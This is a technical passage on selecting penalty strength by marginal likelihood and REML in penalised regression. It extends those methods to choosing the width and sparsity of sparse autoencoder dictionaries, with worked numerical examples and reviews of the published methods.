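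We can use this method without believing that the curve was drawn at random, but the estimate of λ depends on the assumed distribution and can be poor if the real coefficients look nothing like draws from it.

### The marginal likelihood

Minimising the penalised loss over λ as well as u would simply give λ = 0, as with the L1 penalty of an SAE. The marginal likelihood avoids this by averaging over all possible coefficients, weighted by the prior, instead of using only the best ones:

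$$p(y \mid \lambda, \sigma^2) = \int p(y \mid u)\,p(u)\,du$$

In the normal case this integral has an exact answer. The exponent is quadratic in u, so it equals its value at the best estimate û plus a quadratic in u − û. The second part is a standard normal integral, which depends only on the determinant of the curvature matrix. The result is

$$-2\log p(y) = n\log(2\pi\sigma^2) + \underbrace{\frac{\lVert y - Z\hat u\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}}_{\text{fit}} + \underbrace{\frac{\lambda\lVert \hat u\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}}_{\text{penalty}} + \underbrace{\log\left|I + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}Z^{\mathsf T}Z\right|}_{\text{flexibility}}$$

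and the best λ makes it as small as possible. The fit and penalty terms together are the loss from before, divided by σ². The log-determinant is new, and it grows as λ shrinks. For each independent direction, it adds twice the logarithm of the ratio between the coefficient's standard deviation before and after seeing the data. A coefficient that could have been almost anything, and that the data then pin down tightly, costs a lot.

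MacKay (2003) explains the complexity penalty in terms of prediction. A simple model makes precise predictions, while a complex one can produce a greater variety of data sets. Since the complex model's probabilities must sum to one, it spreads them more thinly and gives less to the data that actually occurred. In a comment on the blog post *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011), MacKay wrote the same decomposition as the best-fit likelihood times an "Occam factor". In the formula above, the penalty term and the log-determinant together make up that factor.

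For counts or yes/no outcomes, the integral usually has no closed form. Wood (2011), in *Fast stable restricted maximum likelihood and marginal likelihood estimation of semiparametric generalized linear models*, uses the Laplace approximation, which replaces the logarithm of the integrand with a quadratic that has the same peak and the same curvature there, then integrates the result. For a fixed number of coefficients, the relative error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and the approximation is exact for normal outcomes. Wood checked the approximation by random sampling. The largest error in the log criterion was about 0.3, for yes/no data, and the errors in the other examples were about ten times smaller. These errors were unimportant compared with the uncertainty in λ.

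### What REML adds

Estimating the variance of a small sample shows why the fixed effects need separate treatment. Suppose we draw three measurements, 1, 3 and 5, from a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and variance σ². Their average is 3, and their squared deviations from it sum to R = 8. Maximum likelihood estimates μ as 3 and σ² as 8/3 ≈ 2.67. This variance estimate is too low on average, because the squared deviations from the sample average never sum to more than those from the true mean.

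Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) averages over μ too, and gives every value of μ equal weight:

$$\int (\sigma^2)^{-n/2}\exp\left(-\frac{R + n(\bar y - \mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)d\mu \;\propto\; (\sigma^2)^{-(n-1)/2}\exp\left(-\frac{R}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The integral contributes one factor of σ, which changes n to n − 1 in the exponent. The maximum is now at R/(n − 1) = 4, the usual unbiased estimate. With p fixed coefficients instead of one mean, REML divides by n − p.

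The correction hardly matters for a straight line fitted to 400 points, where p is only 2, but it becomes important when p is a sizeable fraction of n. If p is half of n, the maximum likelihood estimate of the noise variance is on average half the true value, and more data will not fix this if p grows in proportion to n.

In the curve model, Wood treats the fixed effects as coefficients with a flat prior and integrates them out along with the random ones. Let β hold all the coefficients, let X be the matrix that turns them into fitted values, and let S be the penalty matrix, which is zero for the straight line. The REML criterion is then

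$$-2\log L_R = \frac{\lVert y - X\hat\beta\rVert^2 + \lambda\hat\beta^{\mathsf T}S\hat\beta}{\sigma^2} + \log|X^{\mathsf T}X + \lambda S| - \log|\lambda S|_+ + \text{terms without }\lambda$$

where $|\cdot|_+$ multiplies only the nonzero eigenvalues. REML has one limitation that ordinary marginal likelihood does not have. A flat prior has no natural height, so the restricted likelihoods of two models with different fixed effects aren't comparable. Wood recommends ordinary marginal likelihood for such comparisons.

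### Ten coefficients worked by hand

Suppose there are ten random coefficients and no fixed ones, so REML and marginal likelihood are the same. The columns of Z are orthonormal (perpendicular and of length one), and the noise variance is known to be 1. Let $b_j$ be the raw least-squares estimate of coefficient j, and suppose the ten squares $b_j^2$ sum to 30.

Each $b_j$ is the true coefficient, with variance τ², plus noise with variance 1. Its total variance is τ² + 1, and the estimate of this from the data is 30/10 = 3. So τ² = 2 and λ = 1/2. With orthonormal columns, the penalised estimate is $\hat u_j = b_j/(1+\lambda)$, so each coefficient shrinks to two thirds of its raw value.

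The terms of the criterion show how this value of λ arises. The table leaves out the parts that do not depend on λ.

| λ | Fit | Penalty | Log-determinant | Total | Effective degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 2.48 | 23.98 | 26.71 | 9.09 |
| 0.5 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 10.99 | 20.99 | 6.67 |
| 2 | 13.33 | 6.67 | 4.05 | 24.05 | 3.33 |
| 10 | 24.79 | 2.48 | 0.95 | 28.23 | 0.91 |

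The total is lowest at λ = 0.5, but without the log-determinant it would be lowest at the smallest λ. If the ten squares had summed to 10 or less, noise alone could account for them, and the best τ² would be zero. The penalty would then be infinite, and all ten coefficients would be set to zero.

The last column measures how strongly the fitted values follow the data. Its general formula is

$$\mathrm{edf} = \mathrm{tr}\big\{(Z^{\mathsf T}Z + \lambda I)^{-1}Z^{\mathsf T}Z\big\} = \sum_j \frac{d_j}{d_j + \lambda}$$

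where the $d_j$ are the eigenvalues of $Z^{\mathsf T}Z$. The trace adds up how far each fitted value moves when its own observation moves by one unit. In the example every $d_j$ is 1, so each coefficient counts as 1/1.5 = 2/3 of a degree of freedom and the ten add up to 6.67. This formula assumes a fixed λ and a fixed set of coefficients, and the count changes when the data also select which coefficients are nonzero.

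### Reaching the answer in steps

Most models have no closed formula for the best λ, so software has to improve it step by step. The Fellner-Schall update, named after two statisticians who developed it in 1986 and 1991, mostly reuses quantities that the fit already requires. Wood and Fasiolo (2018), in *A generalized Fellner-Schall method for smoothing parameter estimation*, extend it to a wide range of penalties. For q coefficients with the penalty λ‖u‖², it is

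$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \sigma^2\,\frac{q/\lambda - \mathrm{tr}\{(Z^{\mathsf T}Z + \lambda I)^{-1}\}}{\lVert\hat u\rVert^2}\,\lambda$$

At λ = 0.5, the ten shrunken coefficients have a sum of squares of 30 × 4/9 = 13.33, and the trace is 10/1.5 = 6.67. The update gives 0.5 × (20 − 6.67)/13.33 = 0.5, so the value found above is a fixed point. Starting from λ = 1, successive updates give 0.667, 0.556 and 0.519, each removing two thirds of the remaining distance to 0.5.

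Wood and Fasiolo explain why each update moves λ in the direction that increases the restricted likelihood. The likelihood rises with λ when the numerator of the fraction exceeds ‖û‖²/σ² and falls when it is smaller, and the update multiplies λ by the ratio of these two quantities. They also prove that the numerator is positive, which keeps λ positive. A step can still be too long, so they halve it until the likelihood improves. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, a standard alternative, takes shorter steps. In the example, its step from λ = 1 reaches only 0.8.

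Multiplying out the numerator gives a simpler form of the same update:

$$\tau^2_{\text{new}} = \frac{\lVert\hat u\rVert^2}{\mathrm{edf}}$$

In the example this is 13.33/6.67 = 2. Like the sample variance, the formula divides a sum of squares by degrees of freedom, but here the degrees of freedom are fractional. *On the estimation of variance parameters in non-standard generalised linear mixed models* (Rodríguez-Álvarez, Durban and colleagues, 2018) attributes this form to a 1977 paper by the statistician David Harville and shows that the denominator is the trace that defines the effective degrees of freedom.

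Wood and Fasiolo use a matching formula for the noise variance, dividing the residual sum of squares by n minus the effective degrees of freedom. Suppose the ten coefficients came from 110 observations, and the part of the data outside the ten basis directions had a sum of squares of 100. Shrinkage leaves another 30/9 = 3.33 unexplained, so the residual sum of squares is 103.33. Dividing by 110 − 6.67 = 103.33 gives a noise variance of exactly 1, so the two estimates are consistent with each other.

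MacKay arrived at the same update from Bayesian statistics. In the 1992 paper *Bayesian Interpolation*, MacKay sets the penalty by maximising the marginal likelihood, there called the evidence, and interprets the answer through the number of parameters that the data effectively determine. Tipping (2001), in *Sparse Bayesian Learning and the Relevance Vector Machine*, applies this approach with a separate variance for each coefficient, known as a relevance prior. The update becomes

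$$\tau^2_{j,\text{new}} = \frac{\hat u_j^2}{\gamma_j}$$

where $\gamma_j$ is the share of one degree of freedom that coefficient j uses.

Giving each coefficient its own variance can remove some coefficients altogether. Faul and Tipping's *Analysis of Sparse Bayesian Learning* (2001) shows that, with the other variances fixed, the marginal likelihood has a single maximum in the remaining one, given by a closed formula. Under a condition that can be checked directly, the maximum is at zero variance, which removes the coefficient. In the orthonormal example with noise variance 1, the best variance for a coefficient with raw estimate $b_j$ is $b_j^2 - 1$ if that is positive and zero otherwise. A raw estimate of 4 then shrinks only to 3.75, and a raw estimate of 0.8 becomes zero. With a single shared variance, they would shrink to 2.67 and 0.53.

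The threshold is lenient, which makes this approach less attractive for a sparse model than it looks. A pure-noise coefficient has a raw estimate beyond ±1 about 32 percent of the time, so nearly a third of the useless coefficients in this example would be kept. Maximising a marginal likelihood over many separate variances protects much less against noise than maximising it over one.

### REML against cross-validation

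Cross-validation sets λ without a prior. The analyst leaves out one observation, fits the curve to the others, measures the error on the missing point, and repeats this for every observation. Generalised cross-validation (GCV) is a shortcut that needs only one fit for each λ:

$$\mathrm{GCV}(\lambda) = \frac{n\lVert y - \hat y\rVert^2}{(n - \mathrm{edf})^2}$$

In the example with 110 observations, GCV also selects λ = 1/2, where its value is 1.065. Removing the penalty entirely (λ = 0) raises GCV only to 1.100, about 3 percent higher, whereas the REML criterion rises without limit as λ approaches zero. Because the GCV minimum is so shallow on that side, random variation in the data can easily move it.

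Wood illustrates this with ten data sets simulated from the same curve. GCV selected values of λ that varied widely and tended to be too small, which makes the fitted curve too wiggly (undersmoothing). The REML values were closer together. Wood also simulated data with no signal, where the right λ is infinite. GCV sometimes had several minima and chose a wiggly curve, while REML performed well. Having several minima also causes a practical problem, because an optimiser may stop at the wrong one.

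Reiss and Ogden (2009), in *Smoothing parameter selection for a class of semiparametric linear models*, show that the equations behind GCV and REML have a similar form, and use this to compare the methods mathematically. According to Wood's summary of their results, GCV is more likely than REML to have several minima in finite samples, and its estimates of λ vary more. However, Wahba and Wang (1995) found that the probability of GCV choosing an extremely small λ, its worst failure, drops quickly as n grows.

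Wood also compared the accuracy of the fitted curves, using 200 simulated data sets for each of five kinds of outcome, including normal values, counts and yes/no data. Each data set had 400 observations that depended on three predictors, and the model included a fourth, irrelevant predictor. REML had a lower mean squared error than GCV or AIC (an information criterion that also targets prediction error) for all five kinds of outcome. GCV and AIC had a long tail of large errors, which seems to come from a minority of data sets that they overfitted badly. When noise made up only 5 percent of the variance, ordinary marginal likelihood did best and REML was a close second.

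The theoretical case for GCV concerns very large samples. *Smoothing parameter selection in two frameworks for penalized splines* (Krivobokova, 2012) compares REML with Mallows' Cp, a close relative of GCV. If the true curve is a random draw from the prior, both methods approach the same optimal λ, and REML's choice varies less. If the curve is a fixed function that is smoother than the prior assumes, REML chooses too small a λ, and the ratio of its error to the best achievable error grows without bound as n increases. Methods based on prediction error adapt to the extra smoothness.

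Both methods can undersmooth, but for different reasons. GCV and Cp are designed to estimate the right λ, but their estimates often miss it. REML's estimates vary less, but they cluster around a value that may be somewhat wrong. In Krivobokova's simulations with a sine curve, the variance of the λ chosen by Cp was about 180 times that of the REML choice at n = 350, and about 480 times at n = 1,000. Cp still gave much more accurate curves than REML at n = 1,000, though the difference was much smaller at n = 350.

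Krivobokova then changed the penalty from the second derivative of the curve to the fourth, which amounts to a prior that expects smoother curves. With this penalty, REML beat Cp at n = 1,000, whether Cp used the new penalty or the original one. The problem at n = 1,000 was therefore mostly a poor prior, which an analyst can replace. Krivobokova suggests a way to choose the order of the derivative from the data, but tests it only briefly.

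For a few hundred noisy observations, the evidence favours REML. With much larger samples, GCV's instability matters less and a wrong prior matters more, so the choice depends on how much the analyst trusts the prior.

### Why the number of knots matters little

The number of basis functions is the width of a penalised curve, and statisticians give it surprisingly little attention. Wand and Ormerod report a common default of one knot for every four distinct values of x, up to a maximum of 35. In Krivobokova's simulations, the error hardly changed once there were 15 to 20 knots.

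The reason is that the penalty treats the components unequally. Extra knots mostly add components that oscillate faster, and with a second-derivative penalty, the penalty on the j-th component grows roughly as j⁴. Suppose λ is such that the eighth component shrinks by half. Component j then keeps a share of about

$$\frac{1}{1 + (j/8)^4}$$

of its raw value. The 16th component keeps 6 percent and the 32nd keeps 0.4 percent. All the components after the 32nd, however many there are, add only about 0.04 effective degrees of freedom. Once the basis can represent the curve, λ controls the complexity and the number of knots barely matters.

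This works less well when λ is unstable. Krivobokova fitted the relationship between age and stunted growth in 4,651 Kenyan children, where the signal was weak. As the number of knots rose from 10 to 40, Cp selected increasingly complex curves. The REML curve changed much less, although it still had some implausible bumps at 40 knots. A prior that gave more weight to smoother curves removed them.

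Basis size also matters if the penalty has no ordering. Suppose we add ten useless directions to the ten in the worked example and give all twenty the same prior. On average, the new directions add 10 to the sum of squares, making it 40. The estimated total variance falls to 2, so τ² = 1 and λ = 1. The effective degrees of freedom rise from 6.67 to 10, and the useful coefficients shrink to half their raw values instead of two thirds. The latents of an ordinary SAE have no built-in order either, so widening it is more like adding these directions than like adding knots.

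Marginal likelihood can still help here because it can compare bases as well as values of λ. MacKay, who calls it the evidence, uses it this way. For the same data, −2 log p(y) is 2.9 lower with ten directions than with twenty, so the data are about four times as probable under the smaller basis. This result favors the correct basis only modestly, and it comes from a single small data set.

### What the method assumes

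All of these results rely on a known basis. The analyst chooses the B-splines before looking at the outcomes, and the integral is only over their coefficients. If the basis functions were also estimated from the data, the criterion would have to account for that extra freedom.

The penalty must be quadratic for the integral to be exact. An L1 penalty corresponds to a prior with a sharp corner at zero, and many estimates are exactly zero. The ordinary Laplace approximation needs a smooth peak, so it does not apply at that corner.

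The data must also contain real noise and some way to distinguish it from signal. In the version with 110 observations, the 100 directions outside the basis give an estimate of the noise variance. With only ten observations for the ten coefficients, the data would determine the sum σ² + τ² = 3 but not how to divide it, so λ would be undetermined. If the basis is too small, the part of the curve it cannot represent counts as noise and makes λ too large.

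Finally, each λ must have one best set of coefficients. In the normal model with a quadratic penalty, the loss has a single lowest point, so the REML criterion is a well-defined function of λ that can be optimised. This matters even for ordinary regression. In Wood's comparison, an older method updated λ using a criterion that changed with every new set of coefficients. It failed on between 7 and 22 of the 200 data sets for each of the four non-normal outcomes. Wood's method finds the best coefficients for each λ before changing λ, and it converged every time. SAE training has no such guarantee, since two random starts with the same settings can end in different dictionaries.

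## Marginal likelihood when the dictionary is itself learned

A mixed model sets its penalty by averaging over the coefficients of a basis that the analyst fixed in advance, whereas an SAE learns its basis from the same activations it describes. The corresponding average exists for an SAE, but nobody can compute it exactly at a realistic size. To help choose a width, the average has to cover the dictionary as well as the codes.

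### The SAE as a probability model

Suppose each activation is a weighted sum of decoder columns plus noise:

$$x = Dz + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here D is the decoder matrix, and the activations have mean zero, so the model needs no offset. Suppose also that each entry of the code is an independent draw from an exponential distribution with mean b. The negative log density of an activation together with its code is then

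$$\frac{\lVert x - Dz\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{\lVert z\rVert_1}{b} + m\log b + \frac{d}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2)$$

Multiplying the first two terms by 2σ² gives the standard SAE loss with λ = 2σ²/b, so minimising that loss at a fixed λ finds the most probable codes. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) use this interpretation in *Priors in Time* to work out what SAEs assume about language. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) do the same for image models in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*. The encoder only approximates the most probable code, because it computes each code in one pass instead of searching for the best one.

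In mixed-model terms, the codes are random effects, since each token's codes are a new draw from a distribution of unknown scale. The dictionary corresponds to the fixed effects because it is unknown and shared by all tokens. The penalty λ again depends on the size of the noise relative to the typical size of the coefficients. The main difference is that the codes are multiplied by the unknown dictionary, whereas a mixed model multiplies its random effects by a known matrix.

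### Why the training loss cannot set λ

The term m log b makes the prior integrate to one. It does not affect the codes when b is fixed, so Lubana et al. and Mencattini et al. omit it. Without it, the loss is lowest at λ = 0, as before.

Including the term causes the opposite failure. If every code is zero, the reconstruction error stays finite at ‖x‖², but m log b falls without limit as b approaches zero. Maximising the joint density over the codes and b therefore sends the codes to zero and λ to infinity.

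Maximizing the joint density of activations and codes strongly favours shrinking the codes and b towards zero. In the GPT-2 example with 16,384 latents, suppose each of the 768 entries has variance one and the SAE explains half of that variance, so σ² = 0.5. Setting all codes to zero then lowers the log joint density by 384 nats per token (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm), but making b ten times smaller raises it by 16,384 × ln 10, or about 37,700 nats. The decoder columns must keep a fixed length here too.

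The mixed model with ten coefficients, where the best λ was 0.5, has the same problem. Its joint criterion is the fit plus the penalty minus 10 ln λ. The criterion is 16.9 at λ = 0.5, 4.2 at λ = 10 and −16.4 at λ = 100, and it keeps falling as λ grows. Averaging over the coefficients adds 10 ln(1 + λ), which moves the minimum back to λ = 0.5.

The joint criterion uses only the height of the density at its best point. As the prior narrows around zero, that height grows without limit, but the region it covers shrinks at the same rate. An average takes both into account. For the SAE it is

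$$p(x \mid D, b, \sigma^2) = \int p(x \mid z, D, \sigma^2)\,p(z \mid b)\,dz$$

As b approaches zero, the marginal density of the activations approaches that of pure noise, which is finite and usually fits the activations badly. A very large b spreads the probability over too wide a range. The best b lies in between, so the data can determine λ once the codes have been averaged out.

### The price of an active latent

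Under an exponential prior, a code entry is never exactly zero, but most latents of an SAE are off on most tokens. A spike-and-slab prior allows for this. Each latent is off with probability 1 − π (the spike), and otherwise takes a value from a continuous distribution with density s (the slab). The negative log prior of a code is

$$-m\log(1-\pi) + \sum_{j:\,z_j \neq 0}\left[\log\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} - \log s(z_j)\right]$$

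If the slab is nearly flat over the values that occur, every active latent adds about the same amount. The most probable code then minimises the reconstruction error plus λ‖z‖₀, where λ is 2σ² times the bracket. This is the form of the L0 penalty that He and colleagues use with JumpReLU.

In the GPT-2 example, 64 of 16,384 latents are active, so π = 1/256 and each active latent adds a penalty of ln 255 = 5.54 nats before the slab terms. Doubling the width at the same L0 halves π and raises the penalty to 6.24 nats, an increase of about ln 2. Because π is L0 divided by the width m, the penalty depends on both sparsity and width, so an analyst can't choose one independently of the other.

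The slab adds to the price. Take one latent with a decoder column of length one and a normal slab with variance τ². Let a be the component of the activation along that column, after subtracting what the other latents contribute. Averaging over the latent's value, it is more likely to be on than off when

$$\frac{a^2}{2\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2} > \log\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} + \frac12\log\left(1+\frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

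With τ = 5σ, the slab adds 1.63 nats and the threshold is a = 3.86σ. Doubling the width raises the threshold to 4.04σ. On a typical token, noise alone would push about two of the 16,384 latents beyond 3.86σ in either direction. This threshold is much stricter than the one that results from giving each coefficient its own variance, which kept nearly a third of the useless coefficients in the orthonormal example.

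Each latent can also have its own firing rate. A latent that fires on one token in a million lowers the log prior by 13.8 nats each time it fires, so it needs a higher threshold than a common one. This fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's suspicion that the right sparsity is a set of thresholds, one per latent.

If the model is exactly right, averaging with the true rate is the best possible method. Sakata and Kabashima (2013), in *Sample Complexity of Bayesian Optimal Dictionary Learning*, prove this for noiseless data from a random dictionary of known width. In their calculations, the true rate gave lower errors than rates 20 percent too low or 50 percent too high. Using a method from statistical physics, they also found that the data identify the dictionary once the number of samples exceeds

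$$\frac{m\,d}{d - L_0}$$

For the GPT-2 example, the formula gives only about 17,900 tokens. It describes very large random dictionaries, and an algorithm may need many more samples to find the answer. Still, the result suggests that 500 million tokens would be plenty if activations followed the model.

### Why width needs an average over the dictionary

Averaging over the codes does not by itself limit the width. If each latent has its own rate, an extra latent can have a rate of zero, so the highest likelihood never falls as the width grows, just as the best training error never rises.

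The marginal likelihood penalizes width when the analyst also averages over the dictionary, as REML does with fixed effects. An extra latent then has to improve the fit by more than the penalty for the 768 unknown entries in its column. Models with different fixed effects can't be compared under REML's flat prior, so the dictionary columns need a proper prior.

REML's correction to the noise variance hardly matters here. The decoder has about 12.6 million weights, while 500 million activations contain 384 billion numbers, so dividing by n − p instead of n changes the variance by about 0.003 percent. Averaging over the dictionary is useful mainly for comparing widths.

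### How to approximate the average

With a spike-and-slab prior, the average for a single token includes 2^m patterns of active latents. Variational inference avoids this sum by choosing a simpler distribution q over the codes. For any q,

$$\log p(x) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x \mid z)] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, \text{prior}) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, \text{posterior})$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is never negative. The posterior is the distribution of codes given the activation. The last term cannot be computed directly, but dropping it leaves a lower bound on log p(x) that an optimiser can raise. The negative of this bound is the free energy. The size of the dropped term varies between settings, so the setting with the highest bound may not have the highest likelihood.

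Suppose an analyst doubles the width by copying every latent and halving each copy's rate. The distribution of activations hardly changes, so with the dictionary fixed, the exact likelihood stays about the same. On a token with 64 active latents, either copy of each could be on, which gives 2⁶⁴ equally good patterns. Halving the rates lowers the log-probability of any single pattern by ln 2 per active latent, but the exact likelihood includes all the patterns, which cancels the loss. If q treats the latents as independent, it has to concentrate on one pattern, because otherwise both copies or neither would often be on. Its bound is therefore lower by 64 × ln 2, or 44 nats per token. A loose bound can thus heavily penalize a wider dictionary even when the exact likelihood is about the same.

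An ordinary SAE encoder makes the bound looser still. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, study latents that are either on or off. They prove that if a latent's column overlaps with another without being parallel to it, no function of a single projection of the activation can give the exact probability that the latent is on. They compare this to a wet lawn, which could be due to rain or a sprinkler. A wet roof makes the sprinkler less likely, but only because it suggests rain. Most SAE encoders compute each latent from one projection. TopK is an exception, because whether a latent fires also depends on the other latents.

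Updating the codes repeatedly allows latents to compete in this way. Vafaii and colleagues prove that such updates reach the best independent q under a condition that holds whenever all columns are equally long and shorter than 2σ. Longer columns may produce several local optima, one for each competing explanation. This guarantee does not cover the latents that matter most, because an on/off latent with a rate of 1/256 needs a column longer than about 3.3σ for the improvement in fit to outweigh the prior's penalty for turning it on, on a typical token where it is present.

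Sampling doesn't require a simple q. Annealed importance sampling starts with draws from the prior and moves them through a series of intermediate distributions towards the posterior. Each draw accumulates a weight, and the average weight estimates the marginal likelihood. The method can handle many separate explanations, but it is slow.

### A test on natural images

*On Sparsity and Overcompleteness in Image Models* (Berkes, Turner and Sahani, 2007) used both approximations to study how wide and how sparse a dictionary for photographs should be. The prior on each code entry was a Student-t distribution with α degrees of freedom, where a lower α means more values close to zero and a few very large ones. Each dictionary column had its own variance, as in a relevance prior, so the method could start with too many columns and remove some.

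They first generated two-dimensional data from three directions with α = 2.5. Starting from seven columns, the variational method kept the right number at every assumed α except the sparsest, 2.1, where it kept five. Choosing α by the free energy gave values that were too high, but annealed importance sampling came close to the true value. Berkes and colleagues explain that a q with one peak fits the posterior well when the codes are nearly normal and badly when they are very sparse, which biases the bound against sparsity.

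A second test was closer to the real problem. It used artificial data generated from dictionaries of various widths, which had been fitted to 9 × 9 pixel patches of photographs reduced to 36 dimensions. Starting from 108 columns, the method recovered the true width when that width was between half and twice the number of dimensions. It underestimated widths between 2.5 and three times the number of dimensions, possibly because of the looser bound.

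On the real patches, the selected dictionary size was between 1 and 1.3 columns per dimension, or about 36 to 47 columns. The likelihood estimated by annealed importance sampling was highest at α = 2.09, the sparsest setting tried, and was still rising there, so the experiment supports greater sparsity but does not locate the optimum precisely. The free energy ranked the settings in nearly the opposite order, so relying on this variational bound alone would have led to the wrong conclusion about sparsity.

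This dictionary has far fewer latents per dimension than the GPT-2 example, which has 21. The second test makes it unlikely that the method missed a dictionary twice as wide as the image space. However, Berkes and colleagues warn that the result may depend on the Student-t prior, which allows rare but enormous values and may distort the model at high sparsity. The prior also never makes a code exactly zero, and language-model activations may be very different from small image patches. In their project summary, Berkes and colleagues conclude only that linear sparse coding is not enough to explain why the primary visual cortex has 100 to 300 times as many neurons as the area that supplies its input.

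### Variational SAEs

Variational SAEs add a KL term to the training loss, but that term alone does not make the loss a way to choose sparsity. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (Baker and Li, 2025) examines a design whose encoder outputs a mean μ and a variance for each latent. The prior is standard normal, and TopK still decides which latents are active.

Public versions of this design fix the variance at one and do not sample. The KL term is then

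$$\mathrm{KL}\big(N(\mu, I)\,\Vert\,N(0, I)\big) = \tfrac12\lVert\mu\rVert^2$$

The variational SAE is a TopK SAE with an L2 penalty. Baker and Li confirmed this on a small language model, using 13 training runs for each design. The two designs initially gave different results, but after Baker and Li matched five implementation details, the share of variance explained differed by only 0.0003.

The L2 penalty does not discourage redundant latents either, and if anything it favors them. One latent with strength c adds c² to the squared length of the code. Replacing it with two latents, each with the same direction and half the strength, reduces that total to c²/2.

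With a learned variance and real sampling, the share of variance explained was 0.329, compared with 0.900 for an ordinary TopK SAE. Removing the KL term raised it only to 0.351, so the sampling itself caused most of the drop. The noise was added before the TopK step and was at least 80 times larger than the typical gap between the last latent kept and the first one dropped, so two passes over the same token selected almost unrelated sets of latents.

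This failure comes from one design, tested at one layer of a small model. The design's normal prior has no spike at zero, so the probability model does not include the sparsity that TopK imposes, and the user still chooses k. Baker and Li suggest a spike-and-slab prior as a possible remedy.

Vafaii and colleagues build a prior with a spike into an SAE called BeFOND, published in October 2026. Each latent is on or off, and the length of its column determines its strength. There is no encoder. Inference repeatedly updates the probability that each latent is on, and learning moves each latent's prior rate towards its average probability across inputs. The evidence needed to turn a latent on is

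$$\beta\log\frac{1-\pi_j}{\pi_j}$$

With β = 1, this is the spike-and-slab price without a slab.

They trained BeFOND on activations from Gemma-2-2B at widths from 16,384 to 524,288. At the largest width, classifiers using a single BeFOND latent were 78.9 percent accurate on average, compared with 77.4 percent for a Matryoshka SAE. On a test of whether users can change one attribute without changing others, BeFOND scored 0.827 and BatchTopK 0.748. Both of BeFOND's scores rose from the smallest width to the largest, and by more than those of the other designs. In their measurements, BeFOND took 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK.

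These results show that SAEs with an explicit probability model can work at a realistic width, but not that the model can be used to choose the width, because the comparison between widths uses outside tests. A baseline with similar repeated inference but an ordinary optimiser scored only 75.1 percent and 0.685, so better optimisation may explain much of BeFOND's advantage.

The sparsity is also not fully automatic. In the main synthetic experiment, Vafaii and colleagues set β to 1.6 and capped the average prior rate at 0.0003. A latent at that rate carries a penalty of 8.1 nats, which β raises to 13.0. BeFOND also uses the result of each update as the prior for the next, which weakens the original prior. If every step were exact, 200 steps with β = 1.6 would count the evidence from a single activation 125 times. This may help to find good latents, but the result is no longer the posterior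 for one observation, as Vafaii and colleagues acknowledge.

### Priors that switch latents off

Unlike a relevance prior, a beta process removes latents by giving each one its own random activation rate, with most rates close to zero. A common finite version with m latents draws the rates from a beta distribution with parameters a/m and (m − 1)/m, so the expected L0 stays close to a however large m is.

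This seems to make the width irrelevant, but the prior still contains an assumption about it. As m grows, the expected number of latents that are active at least once in N tokens approaches

$$a\left(1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \cdots + \frac1N\right)$$

With a = 64 and 500 million tokens, the expected number of latents is about 1,300. The data can override this expectation, and a second parameter can raise it, but the analyst has to choose both parameters.

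Different priors can also select different widths from the same data. Bhattacharya and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Factor Analysis via Marginalized Dirichlet Process Column Clustering*, compare several priors in factor analysis, a related model in which the hidden variables need not be sparse. On simulated data with five true factors, one established prior selected 13 and another selected 4. With ten true factors, the same two priors selected 22 and 10. Their own prior, which merges identical columns and allows exact zeros, selected the right number both times. They prove that it does not select too few factors as the data grow, but whether it can select too many, which matters more for SAEs, is still an open problem.

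*A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation* (Zhao, Tang et al., 2025) derives two penalties from a probability model. One is the L1 penalty, with weight λ₁. The other, with weight λ₂, sums each latent's largest code in the dataset over all latents, which encourages the dictionary to use fewer latents. The prior on each code entry is a beta distribution that favours values near zero and has a single parameter β (unrelated to BeFOND's β). This gives λ₁ = β − 1 and λ₂ = 1. On image patches, the predicted λ₁ was 1.31 and a grid search found 1.33.

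This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Zhao and colleagues set the noise variance to one because they normalised the data, but if the data and the noise both had variance one, the dictionary would explain none of the variance. Their derivation also omits a factor of two. The corrected formula is λ₁ = 2σ²(β − 1), so the prediction matches the grid search only if σ² is about one half.

In *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026), Zhao, Tang and Li describe a fuller procedure. They train briefly with λ₁ = 0 as a warm-up, estimate β from the resulting codes, calculate λ₁ and a threshold for counting a latent as used, and start training again. They report that a single estimate is enough. Repeating the estimate could cause the collapse that averaging prevents, because smaller codes give a larger β, which increases the penalty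 and shrinks the codes further. Stopping after one estimate avoids this, but the result then depends on the codes at the end of the warm-up.

All of these methods leave some constants to the analyst:

| Method | Estimated from the data | Set by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Berkes and colleagues | Width and α | Form of the prior, final noise level, largest width |
| Bhattacharya and Bhattacharya | Number of factors | Form of the prior, largest number of columns |
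| Zhao and colleagues (2026) | λ₁ and the threshold for use | Noise variance, λ₂, largest width |
| Vafaii and colleagues | Rate of each latent | Width, β, cap on the average rate, number of steps |

Setting a maximum width does little harm if the method selects a width well below it. The noise level is a more serious gap, because λ is proportional to the noise variance σ².

### What the noise means

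The ε in the statistical model stands for everything about an activation that the active latents do not describe, including rare features, curved features and interactions between features. It is not measurement error, because running a language model twice on the same text gives the same activations, apart from small rounding differences.

Real noise averages out over many tokens, but structure missing from the dictionary does not. If a faint pattern recurs across 500 million tokens, adding a latent for it will eventually raise the marginal likelihood. More data can therefore keep widening the selected dictionary, with no natural stopping point. The noise variance also falls as the dictionary captures more structure, which lowers λ and makes it easier for further latents to fire.

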